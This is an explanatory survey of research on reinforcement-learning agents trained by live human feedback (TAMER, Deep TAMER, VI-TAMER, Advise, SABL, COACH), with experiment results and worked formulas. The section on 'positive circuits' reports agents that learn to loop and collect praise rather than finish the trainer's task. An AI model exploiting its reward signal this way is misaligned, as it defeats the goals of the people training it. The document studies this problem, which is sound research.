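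Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2015), in *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, added a simulation in which trying to lower the agent's uncertainty led to poor feedback. They also found that, among trainers who saw the uncertainty graph, those who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire trained worse agents (a correlation of −0.73). An empathetic person may well want to help an agent that seems unsure, but the correlation was one of 24 they tested, so the finding needs to be replicated.

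Even the control group's agents cleared about 14 times as many lines as those in the original Tetris experiment. They used 46 features instead of 22, and the improvement fits Knox and Stone's suspicion that people's ability to judge Tetris was not the main limit on performance. Longer training may also have helped.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, Li, Hung and Whiteson later tested TAMER with a much larger group of trainers, 561 people at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. The agent learned to play a video game.

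### Deep TAMER

For each of these tasks, a programmer had to choose the features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the linear model with a deep neural network so that the agent could learn from screen images. They tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The network's input was the two latest images, which contained 51,200 numbers, and a network with an input that large would normally need far more examples than a person can provide.

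Warnell and colleagues reduced how much feedback the trainer had to give in two ways. First, before collecting human feedback, they used images from random play to train part of the network to compress the screen into 100 numbers and reconstruct it, so the feedback had to train only a small network on top. Second, they stored every feedback signal with the steps it might refer to, and reused stored signals every 10 time steps. Trainers sent a signal only about once every 25 steps, so this gave the network about three and a half times as many updates as new feedback alone.

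They changed the learning rule as well. TAMER compares the trainer's signal with the weighted average of its predictions for the recent steps, while Deep TAMER compares it with each prediction separately:

loss = c × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Here c is the credit of that step. With the Mountain Car credits above, suppose the predictions for steps 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2 and 0, and the trainer sends +1. The weighted average is 1, so TAMER changes nothing. Deep TAMER lowers the prediction for step 3 and raises the one for step 4. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers mean, reasoning that a signal refers to individual actions, but they did not test the change on its own.

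Nine people trained Bowling agents. Each played two games, practised giving feedback for 10 minutes, and then trained a fresh agent for 15 minutes, sending roughly 1,000 signals. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine people trained an agent that played better than they did.

Two standard deep reinforcement-learning methods, Double DQN and A3C, learned nothing useful from the game's score in the same 15 minutes. Earlier researchers had trained such methods for days and reached only 35 to 70 points out of a possible 270. Deep TAMER also beat the best previous result, which came from a system that learned from human demonstrations. When nine people trained the original TAMER on the same images, it learned no useful policy. This shows that the changes worked together, but not how much each contributed.

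Bowling also cast some doubt on the idea that trainers judge an action by foreseeing its effects. Trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, so they were judging the result. Warnell and colleagues had assumed delays spread evenly up to 4 seconds. When they instead used a distribution that Knox and Stone had suggested, which gives delays of more than 2 seconds a probability of only about 1 per cent, the agents learned less well. The drawback of the wider range is that it spreads credit thinly. At 20 decisions a second, it covers about 76 steps, and each receives about 1.3 per cent of the credit.

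Bowling may also have been an unusually favourable test. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) recruited 50 people to train agents for 10 minutes on each task, and compared their own method, *GUIDE*, with an updated Deep TAMER. In their version of Bowling, each roll was a single decision followed by a reward equal to the number of pins knocked down. Deep TAMER, GUIDE and ordinary reinforcement learning performed about equally well, which suggests that human trainers had helped most in the earlier test with the long gap between throw and score. On two harder tasks, finding treasure in a maze and chasing an opponent through one, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than Deep TAMER's. But GUIDE's agents also received the task's own reward, which Deep TAMER ignores, so GUIDE's different handling of human feedback cannot fully explain its higher success rate.

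Better learning rules do not help much if the labels are wrong, and Deep TAMER treats every label as correct. *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports that Deep TAMER's performance degraded badly when 30 per cent of the feedback was incorrect. With a filter first trained on a small set of correct feedback, the agent succeeded at that error rate but did much worse at 40 per cent. A trainer's standards can also drift, so a score of 0.5 may mean something different ten minutes later. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) converts live scores into comparisons between moments close together in time, so the standards have to hold steady only briefly. In three visual tasks, this worked better than predicting the scores directly when the trainer's feedback was high-quality.

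## Why agents trained on praise may avoid finishing a task

When Knox and Stone designed TAMER, they thought the agent didn't need to add up future approval. In 2012 they showed that doing so could also be harmful, because the agent may learn to avoid the goal its trainer is teaching. They called this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

### How circling can pay better than finishing

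The problem arises in *episodic* tasks, where reaching the goal ends the attempt and the agent can earn nothing more from it. Suppose a trainer is teaching a robot to go through a door. Near the door, the robot can walk round a loop of four steps. The trainer praises the first step of each round, which earns +1, and ignores the other three. From the same spot, the robot could go through the door instead, which earns +5 once and ends the attempt. With a discount factor of γ, circling forever is worth

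1 + γ⁴ + γ⁸ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ⁴)

The robot circles at a discount factor of 0.99, where the loop is worth about 25.4, but finishes at 0.5, where the loop is worth about 1.07. Circling and finishing are worth the same at a discount factor of about 0.946. At 0.99, the trainer could make the robot finish by raising the reward for the door above 25.4 or by punishing enough of the loop to cancel the praise. With no discounting, the loop's total reward is infinite, so no reward for the door is large enough.

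Such loops are likely because trainers, like the players in Sophie's Kitchen, tend to praise more than they punish. Knox and Stone reviewed data from 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris and Mountain Car. Of these, 45 had given more praise than punishment in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game had mostly given praise.

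Earlier designers had largely avoided the problem without identifying it. When a programmer writes the reward, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9, but Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie's Kitchen used 0.75. One system for training the controller of an artificial limb used 0.99, but it made a decision every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only about 13 per cent of its value.

### Comparing discount factors

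Knox and Stone first reused the reward models of 19 people who had trained Mountain Car agents. With each model, new agents learned to maximise predicted approval over 4,000 attempts, using discount factors from 0 to 1. An attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. With a discount factor of 1, the agents eventually failed every attempt under all 19 models, and with 0.99 they did so under 18. Yet under every model the agent collected more predicted approval per attempt at 1 than at 0, so learning to maximise approval had led the agents away from the goal. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents that used a discount factor of 1, and all five were going round in circuits.

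Those trainers had been teaching a myopic agent, and they might have treated a far-sighted one differently. So Knox and Stone ran a second experiment in which 42 people each trained an agent that was already using the discount factor under test. The agent moved around a grid of 30 squares, and the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. Training stopped after the agent reached the goal five times or took 300 steps.

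Agents were less likely to reach the goal five times as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone's significance tests imply that all ten agents did so at a discount factor of 0, seven of eight at 0.7, five of ten at 0.9, and one of seven at 1. The groups were small, and the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 0 and 1 is very unlikely to be.

The reward models from 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one positive circuit. Even among trainers who punished more than they praised, half had created one. At each discount factor, the agents that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any of those that did. Positive circuits would explain this result, which would be strange if praise simply followed good performance.

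### VI-TAMER and tasks that continue after the goal

Knox and Stone later named the algorithm from the grid experiment VI-TAMER. It combines TAMER's reward model, Ĥ, with *value iteration*, a method of planning ahead when the agent knows where each action leads. Every 20 milliseconds, VI-TAMER goes through all the squares and updates the value of each one:

V(s) ← the highest value, over all actions a, of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′)

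Here s′ is the square that action a leads to. The agent takes the action with the highest total. With a discount factor of 0, the second term disappears and VI-TAMER acts like ordinary TAMER. VI-TAMER made about 40 of these sweeps for every step the agent took, so its plan reflected new feedback within a few steps. Knox and Stone could therefore attribute the failures to the aim of maximising future approval rather than to slow learning.

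One remedy would be to make every reward negative, so that the agent hurries to end the attempt. Knox and Stone rejected this because it assumes that every ending is a success. If the task can also end in failure, the agent may choose to fail when that is the quickest way to end the attempt.

Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, instead made the task *continuing*. When the agent reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and the rewards it earned from then on still counted towards its earlier choices. In the door example, suppose the robot needs eight steps to return to the door and go through it again. At a discount factor of 0.99, repeated trips are worth 5 ÷ (1 − 0.99⁸), or about 64.7, compared with 25.4 for the loop.

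Making the task continuing also removes the effect of a generally generous trainer. If a trainer adds the same bonus to every step of a continuing task, all policies gain equally, so the best one stays the best. In an episodic task, the bonus favours policies that take longer to finish.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 trainers. At a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 agents reached the goal five times, compared with 14 of 20 at 0.9 and 12 of 23 at 1. They found no significant differences among the discount factors below 1. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes the result at 0.99 as the first consistent success in training a far-sighted agent by live human reward.

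Myopic agents could also learn the route, so Knox and Stone tested what else the successful agents had learned. They started each agent from each of ten squares off the shortest route, and 18 of the 19 agents trained with a discount factor of 0.99 reached the goal from all ten. Then they blocked the shortest route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 trained at 0.9, one of 12 trained at 1, and none trained at lower discount factors. A far-sighted agent can learn that the goal itself is valuable and plan a new way to reach it, while a myopic agent learns only which step its trainer would approve of from each square. Some of the 0.99 agents' advantage in the first test may have come from differences in how often the agents had visited those ten squares during training.

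### Why the problem returned with local updates

VI-TAMER can update every square because there are only 30. In larger tasks, most reinforcement-learning algorithms concentrate their updates on states near the agent. To study the effect, Knox and Stone built aVI-TAMER, which plans by simulating 40-step paths from the agent's current position. They compared the two algorithms on the continuing task at a discount factor of 0.99, with 22 trainers for VI-TAMER and 19 for aVI-TAMER. VI-TAMER's agents first reached the goal after 93 steps on average, and aVI-TAMER's after 272.

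Knox and Stone again suspect that the cause is the trainers' mostly positive feedback. All values start at zero, and this feedback soon makes the values of squares around the agent positive, while distant squares that the planner has not updated stay at zero. The agent therefore prefers to stay where it is, so the trainer has no chance to give the rewards near the goal that might have drawn it there. Maps of the learned values fit this explanation, since squares far from where the agent had been often had no updates. aVI-TAMER also made far fewer updates per step, but Knox and Stone doubt that this mattered much, because four times as many would have deepened its exhaustive search by less than one step.

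Setting the starting values above zero would encourage the agent to explore. But a thorough search would include many actions that the trainer had already discouraged, so the agent would seem unable to learn. Knox and Stone thought that starting values only slightly above zero might work, but did not test this.

Their last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the goal was. VI-TAMER on the continuing task again did best. But on the episodic task, aVI-TAMER did better than VI-TAMER, probably because its weaker planning made it less likely to find the positive circuits. When an agent's objective is wrong, maximising it less well can improve performance on the trainer's task.

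Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for current applications because large tasks will usually require local updates. They consider far-sighted learning on continuing tasks more promising for research because it could let an agent find a better solution than its trainer had in mind.

### Reward as communication

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, propose that people use rewards to communicate rather than to set incentives. Someone setting incentives would try not to reward an agent for going in circles. On the communication account, praise means that the last action was correct, and a learner that understands it this way has no reason to go back for more of the same praise.

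Researchers tested the idea with a virtual dog in a garden of nine squares. A path runs up the left side and along the top to a house, and flowerbeds cover the other four squares. The researchers asked 39 people to teach dogs to reach the house by the path. Each person judged 24 moves, each by a different dog, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers then added up the feedback for a six-step loop that follows the path for three steps and returns through the flowerbeds. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

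Most of these people thought that dogs care about the future as well as the present. Ho, Cushman and colleagues report in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that 35 of the 39 expected a dog to prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. The kind of feedback did not seem to matter. In a repeat with 80 people, half could use only physical feedback, such as shocks and biscuits, and half only words. In the first group, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that contained at least one profitable loop, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

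Judging isolated moves is an artificial task, so the researchers next had 37 people train one dog over eight game days. They scripted the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it received. When the dog walked the six-step loop after two perfect days, its total feedback for the loop still averaged +0.67. In a longer version, with 41 people and seven perfect days, the total fell to +0.19, which was not distinguishable from zero. People still praised the correct steps along the path, but less than before.

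In three further experiments, 540 people trained dogs or a virtual child that did learn from their feedback. Some learners maximised future reward, while others treated each signal as evidence about the behaviour the teacher wanted. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only reaching the goal and punished wrong moves could teach both kinds. The human teachers got both kinds to stay on the path, but the reward-maximisers often walked back and forth collecting praise instead of finishing. Their teachers did not reduce praise for the intermediate steps in response. In the first of these experiments, learners that planned ahead, and so exploited praise most effectively, received more of it than those that learned by trial and error.

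Work on punishment supports the same general view. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that people think different types of punishment send different messages. When someone had misunderstood which type they had received, people predicted that person's later behaviour from the type the person believed it was, not the actual type.

The loops alone do not prove that people meant to communicate, since a person trying to set incentives could fail to notice one. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning make this mistake. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling teachers that the dog only wants to collect treats. If the teachers then removed the loops, that would suggest they had expected the dog to read their feedback as a message. If the loops remained, poor foresight would be the more likely cause.

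The account would also be weaker if teachers stopped praising a learner's correct steps once they saw it circling. Ho and colleagues found no sign that teachers withdrew this praise from the learners that exploited it, though their sessions lasted at most 100 moves and teachers might still adapt with more experience. In Knox and Stone's grid experiment, most trainers of agents with discount factors of 0.99 or 1 punished more than they praised, and one trainer at 0.9 said that only the punishment key seemed to work. This doesn't show that trainers stopped praising correct steps, because a circling agent makes more wrong moves, and a teacher who was simply commenting on each move would punish those too.

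Two of Ho and colleagues' results do not fit the simplest version of their account. In the first experiment, 16 of the 39 people tended to reward any move onto a path square, even one that led away from the house. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Praise also faded in the longer trials, which is hard to explain if praise means only "correct", because a step is still correct after seven perfect days. Ho and colleagues suggest that teachers also consider what the learner already knows, which their model leaves out.

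## Policy Shaping and SABL: feedback as fallible evidence

If praise is a message about which action is correct, a learner can treat it as evidence that may be wrong. Policy Shaping and SABL do this by modelling how often the trainer errs. SABL also models when the trainer stays silent, whereas TAMER ignores silence.

### How Advise weighs "right" and "wrong"

Griffith and colleagues called their Policy Shaping algorithm Advise. After an action, the trainer may label it "right" or "wrong", and Advise assumes that each label is correct with the same probability, C, regardless of the state or the trainer's other labels. Let D be the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely as not to be optimal before any feedback, Bayes' rule gives

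P(optimal) = Cᴰ ÷ (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ)

If C is 0.8, one net "right" gives a probability of 0.80, and two give 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or 0.94. One net "wrong" gives 0.20.

Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each state has only one best action, so a label on one action changes the probabilities of the others. Each action has a weight of (C ÷ (1 − C))ᴰ, and the probability that it is best is its weight divided by the total. Suppose C is 0.8, Pac-Man has four moves, and the trainer has labelled "left" correct once. "Left" then has a weight of 4 and the others 1 each, so the probability that "left" is best rises from 25 to 57 per cent.

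The agent also learns from the game's score, using a version of Q-learning that estimates how likely each action is to be best. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from feedback and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent can only move left or right, and that right has a 60 per cent chance of being best based on the agent's experience but only a 20 per cent chance based on the feedback. The products are 0.32 for left and 0.12 for right, so the agent goes left 73 per cent of the time. If further play raises its own estimate for right to 95 per cent, it goes right 83 per cent of the time despite the feedback. The trainer's influence fades as the agent gains experience, without the programmer having to set a schedule.

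Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated trainer, which let them vary both C and L, the probability that the trainer judges an action. They compared it with reward shaping, which adds feedback to the game's score, and with Action Biasing, which uses feedback as a bonus only when the agent chooses an action. These are the results for Pac-Man, where 0 is the performance of an agent without feedback and 1 is the best possible:

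| Feedback | L | C | Advise | Action Biasing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and correct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Constant but barely better than chance | 1.0 | 0.55 | −0.01 | −0.33 | −0.47 |
| Rare but correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Advise gained more from correct labels on a tenth of the actions than from nearly random labels on all of them. Its main advantage was that bad feedback did almost no harm. The comparison favored Advise, because the researchers gave it the true value of C but had tuned the other methods for perfect feedback. But no single setting would have suited Action Biasing in every case. A bonus of 1,000 points improved learning in Pac-Man when C was 0.8 and badly hurt it when C was 0.55.

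A designer would rarely know C. When its true value was 0.8 and the estimate was 0.55, Advise learned little faster than an agent without feedback. An estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both test games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. At 1.0, one mistaken "wrong" label rules out a good action until another label cancels it, which may never happen if feedback is rare.

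Advise also keeps separate counts for every state, so a label for one state has no effect on similar states. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that generalises from the labels, and tested it in simulation.

### Human teachers

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) tested the method with 26 volunteers, who watched videos of Pac-Man games and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The researchers set C to 0.7, trained new agents with each person's labels and averaged the scores over 1,000 games. On one board, agents scored 426 points without feedback, 444 with labels from a simulated trainer and 462 with labels from people. On another, the scores were 354, 372 and 413.

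The simulated trainer did worse, probably because it had only one way to win and marked other winning moves as wrong. People could approve of several strategies. A person can therefore sometimes teach better than a program that has a correct solution.

The volunteers were silent for 30 per cent of the actions. Cederborg and colleagues found that agents learned better when they counted silence as "good" than when they counted it as "bad". This held even for volunteers who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the result is weak evidence that people use silence to approve, because the moves in the videos were better than random, and labelling all of them "good" also worked better than labelling all of them "bad".

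### What silence can mean

A dog trainer who gives treats for good behaviour and otherwise does nothing also gives the dog information by withholding a treat. In 2014, Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, introduced SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) to use this information. Its model of the trainer has three parameters. The error rate, ε, is the probability that the trainer misjudges whether an action was correct. The other two, μ₊ and μ₋, are the probabilities that the trainer says nothing after judging an action correct or incorrect. Together they give the probability of each response:

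| Response | If the action was correct | If the action was incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

Take a trainer who punishes most mistakes but seldom praises, with ε at 0.05, μ₊ at 0.9 and μ₋ at 0.1. Silence follows a correct action with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86, and an incorrect one with probability 0.14. If the agent has four possible moves and no idea which is right, the move it tries has a 25 per cent chance of being correct. After one silence, that becomes

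0.25 × 0.86 ÷ (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.14) = 0.67

A second silence after the same move raises the probability to 0.93. For a trainer who mostly rewards, μ₊ and μ₋ swap values, and one silence lowers the probability from 0.25 to 0.05. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information.

SABL weighs explicit rewards and punishments exactly as Advise weighs labels when C is 1 − ε. Unlike Advise, it learns only from the trainer and doesn't use a game score. It also counts only the trainer's last signal for each action, so a trainer who presses the wrong key can correct the mistake.

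SABL needs values for μ₊ and μ₋ in advance, but a second algorithm, I-SABL, infers them. Where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right, the agent can compare how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong actions, and use the pattern elsewhere. In each situation it chooses the action with the highest value of

α(n₊ − n₋) + βn₀

where n₊, n₋ and n₀ count the rewards, punishments and silences that followed that action. The weight β is positive if the trainer tends to be silent after correct actions and negative if the silence tends to follow mistakes. I-SABL alternates between estimating the weights and choosing the actions until the choices stop changing.

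### How people trained SABL

The researchers asked people to train a cartoon dog to chase rats from a field. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the field's edge, and the dog could run in four directions. The volunteers included students and members of online dog-training groups.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 sessions from two such studies by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones. Trainers usually responded only to correct actions in 125 sessions and to both kinds in 93. Six sessions were mostly punishment, and three had little feedback. In 519 sessions with paid online workers, trainers usually responded to both kinds of action in 446, and only four sessions were mostly punishment. Changing the dog to a robot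 made no significant difference. Silence most clearly means "correct" when the trainer mostly punishes, which happened in only 10 of the 746 sessions. The mix of strategies depended heavily on whom the researchers recruited.

In the first volunteer study, SABL assumed that μ₊ and μ₋ were equal, so it ignored silence. It still learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 per cent for a method modelled on TAMER and 19 per cent for one modelled on Cobot. Those methods averaged feedback as numbers and added up repeated signals, so the study cannot separate the effect of SABL's error model from the effect of counting only the last signal.

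The second study directly tested the use of silence. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions and SABL in 23 per cent. Most of these trainers had experience with dogs and mainly gave rewards, which favoured I-SABL. In a simulated grid world with a trainer who mostly punished, I-SABL identified the intended behaviour after about 15 explicit signals, while SABL, when set to ignore silence, needed 37. But SABL usually failed to learn at all when it treated a mostly rewarding trainer as a mostly punishing one, because it counted silence after each mistake as approval.

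### Are errors independent and accuracy constant?

From the explicit feedback, Loftin and colleagues estimated average error rates of 8.5 per cent among the volunteers and 3.4 per cent in one group of online workers. Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which would make 5 per cent of their comparisons wrong. Loftin's task was easy, in that anyone could see where the rat was, and the estimated rates do not show whether the errors were independent.

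Advise treats a teacher's labels as independent, but Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that they may not be, since a teacher who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose a teacher whose labels are right 80% of the time (C = 0.8) wrongly believes that a good move is bad and marks it "wrong" five times. Advise calculates odds of 1,024 to 1 against the move. If all five labels come from the same misunderstanding, they are worth no more than one label, or odds of 4 to 1, so the repeated feedback only makes the agent more confident in the teacher's mistake.

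Accuracy can also vary from one part of a task to another. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz give the example of a teacher who does not know how far a robot's arm can bend and gives bad feedback only near that limit. Their algorithm, REPaIR, checks each label against the best total reward the agent has earned in any attempt that included the labelled action. It keeps praise for actions that appear in successful attempts, reverses praise for those that appear only in the worst ones, and discards doubtful labels. They tested it with simulated feedback that was wrong in randomly selected states. At every error rate, Policy Shaping with REPaIR did at least as well as Policy Shaping alone did with most of the other values of C they tried.

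Trainers also differ in accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended Advise to estimate a separate C for each trainer by comparing the trainer's labels with what the agent had learned from the game. With eight simulated trainers whose accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, the estimates converged on the true values. A trainer who was right 20 per cent of the time was as useful as one who was right 80 per cent of the time, because the agent could reverse the labels. When the researchers instead fixed C at 0.8 for every trainer, the inaccurate ones severely harmed the agent's learning.

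Both corrections depend on a reliable task reward. Without one, an agent with a single trainer cannot tell whether the trainer is wrong 80 per cent of the time, or is right 80 per cent of the time and wants the opposite behaviour. This limits the use of the corrections in tasks where people give feedback because nobody can write the reward.

A trainer's strategy can also change during a session. In the first volunteer study, trainers kept the same strategy in about 85 per cent of sessions, but in 7 per cent they began by mostly rewarding and later punished mistakes as well. One trainer described rewarding the dog only occasionally as it improved, so that silence no longer implied a mistake. SABL and I-SABL assume a fixed strategy. MacGlashan and colleagues later designed COACH for feedback that changes with the agent's behaviour.

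### Thumbs up or marks out of ten

People's standards can shift even when the behaviour they judge stays the same. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, showed 90 online workers 200 short clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half the workers gave *binary* feedback, "good" or "bad", and half gave *scalar* feedback, a number from 0 to 10. The workers were not told that the second 100 clips repeated the first 100 in the same order.

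On average, workers who gave binary feedback repeated their answer for 76.3 per cent of the clips. Those who gave numbers repeated the exact number for 25.2 per cent, came within one point for 58.2 per cent, and within two points for 77.7 per cent. Yu and colleagues conclude that scalar feedback is about as consistent as binary feedback if small differences do not matter. Two points is a generous margin on this scale. However, two random numbers would fall within it only about 40 per cent of the time, while two random binary answers would match half the time.

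If each binary answer had the same chance of being correct and errors were independent, 76.3 per cent agreement would imply a C of about 0.86. But repeating a mistake also counts as agreement, so true accuracy could be lower. Some of the changes were not random. The overall pattern of feedback changed significantly between the two halves for 15 of the 45 people who gave binary feedback and 27 of the 45 who gave numerical feedback. More than half of all workers became more generous.

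People also used the scale differently, so a 6 could be praise from one person and criticism from another. Yu and colleagues' correction, STEADY, sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative group. It starts by splitting the first 20 ratings at their average, then puts each new rating in whichever group keeps the two groups further apart. The learning algorithm receives the positive or negative label multiplied by a weight based on how clearly the rating belongs to its group.

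The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran it on the robot. On a scale from −50 to 14, agents trained on numeric feedback corrected by STEADY scored on average 4.22 points higher than those trained on binary feedback and 5.12 points higher than those trained on uncorrected numeric feedback. The extra detail in numeric feedback therefore helped only after correction. A simpler method, which counted a rating as positive if it exceeded the average of the last 20, scored 6.07 points lower than STEADY. One likely reason is that, during a run of good moves, it labels the weaker ones as bad.

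## COACH: feedback that depends on how the agent has been behaving

Policy Shaping and SABL allow for a trainer's mistakes but assume, as TAMER does, that the correct label for an action stays the same throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption by asking people to judge the same step by a virtual dog after seeing the dog behave well, badly or somewhere in between.

### One step, three histories

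The researchers asked online workers to train a dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and gave examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares. An alright dog avoided them but took a detour, starting with a step to the left. A good dog took the shortest permitted route.

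After every step, the worker moved a slider that ran from −50 to 50. Its labels included praise, treats, scolding and a mild electric shock, with "do nothing" at zero. Each worker trained the dog for three walks. The researchers had scripted the walks, so the feedback had no effect on them. On the last walk every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the feedback for its first step:

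| Route on the first two walks | The last walk was | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | an improvement | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | no change | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | a decline | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had watched a bad dog tended to reward the step, while the other two groups tended to punish it. Feedback for the improving dog differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. If people judged actions by a fixed standard, all three groups should have given about the same feedback.

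In earlier work, trainers of Cobot and of TAMER agents gave less feedback as training went on, which could have been a response to the agent's progress or a result of fatigue. In this experiment, everyone had to respond to every step, and all of them judged the step in question at the same point in the session. Fatigue might make people respond more weakly, but it would not lead one group to praise a step that another group punished.

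MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part, though their statistics would fit groups of roughly 15 to 25. People within a group disagreed. Among those who saw the dog improve, the mean feedback was far below the median, so some must have punished the step. The experiment cannot show whether people were judging the dog's general ability or just comparing the walk with the previous one. Either kind of judgment would be a problem for an algorithm that expects a fixed label.

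### Why the advantage fits

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures an action against what the agent's current policy would achieve. Suppose an agent can take three actions in some state, worth 0, 1 and 2. The advantage of each depends on which one the agent usually takes:

| The agent nearly always takes | V(s) | Advantage of worst action | Advantage of middle action | Advantage of best action |
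|---|---|---|---|---|
| the worst action | about 0 | about 0 | about +1 | about +2 |
| the middle action | about 1 | about −1 | about 0 | about +1 |
| the best action | about 2 | about −2 | about −1 | about 0 |

The middle action is always worth 1, but the trainer praises it when the agent prefers the worst action and punishes it when the agent prefers the best. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) calls this model of feedback policy-dependent. It calls TAMER's model policy-independent, because TAMER treats feedback as reflecting an action's worth under the policy the trainer wants. A policy-independent trainer would rate the three actions 0, 1 and 2 in every row.

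Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback that depends on how the animal has been behaving. They reward a large improvement more than a small one, praise a good action less as the animal adopts it, and reward an imperfect action until the animal can do better, then punish that action. MacGlashan and colleagues call this last technique policy shaping, which is unrelated to the algorithm of that name. They argue that learning algorithms should support these techniques because they save the trainer effort and give the learner a direction to follow even when it is far from the goal.

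The advantage does not exactly match the feedback people gave in the experiment. A dog that keeps taking the alright route is doing no better or worse than usual, so the advantage of its first step is about 0. But people gave it −18.3 on average, slightly harsher than the feedback for the dog that got worse. They may have been punishing it for failing to improve, or for ignoring two walks' worth of feedback. The results are good evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

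### Putting the trainer in place of the critic

COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses feedback to adjust the policy directly. It starts from a standard result about *policy gradients*, the direction in which to change a policy to improve its return fastest. If θ stands for the numbers that define the policy and ρ for its expected return, then

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and ∇π(s, a) is the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. The weight d(s) reflects how often the agent visits s, with later visits discounted. In effect, the formula makes each action more likely in proportion to its value.

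The agent cannot sum over every state and action, but it can estimate the sum from the ones it encounters. It takes some actions more often than others, so it divides each contribution by the action's probability to keep frequent actions from counting too much. A single step then contributes Q(s, a) × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a).

The probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Subtracting the same number from the value of every action in a state therefore leaves the average update unchanged. If that number is V(s), then Q(s, a) becomes the advantage. An ordinary actor-critic method has its critic estimate the advantage from the task's reward. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback, f, instead:

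θ ← θ + αf × ∇π(s, a) ÷ π(s, a)

Suppose the policy stores a preference for each of three actions, all starting at 0, and gives each action a probability proportional to e raised to its preference. The agent takes one action and the trainer sends +1. With a learning rate of 0.3, the preference for the chosen action rises by 0.2 and the other two fall by 0.1, so the chosen action's probability rises from 33 to 40 per cent. Once the agent takes that action 95 per cent of the time, the same feedback raises its preference by only 0.015.

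When the trainer gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy doesn't change. This suits a trainer whose feedback follows the advantage, because silence then means the action was about as good as usual. A satisfied trainer can stop responding without turning off a training mode.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that COACH converges to a local optimum if the feedback for an action equals, on average, Q(s, a) minus some amount that is the same for every action in that state. A local optimum is a policy that no small change would improve. The condition still holds if the trainer is equally generous about every action in a state, or makes random mistakes that average out.

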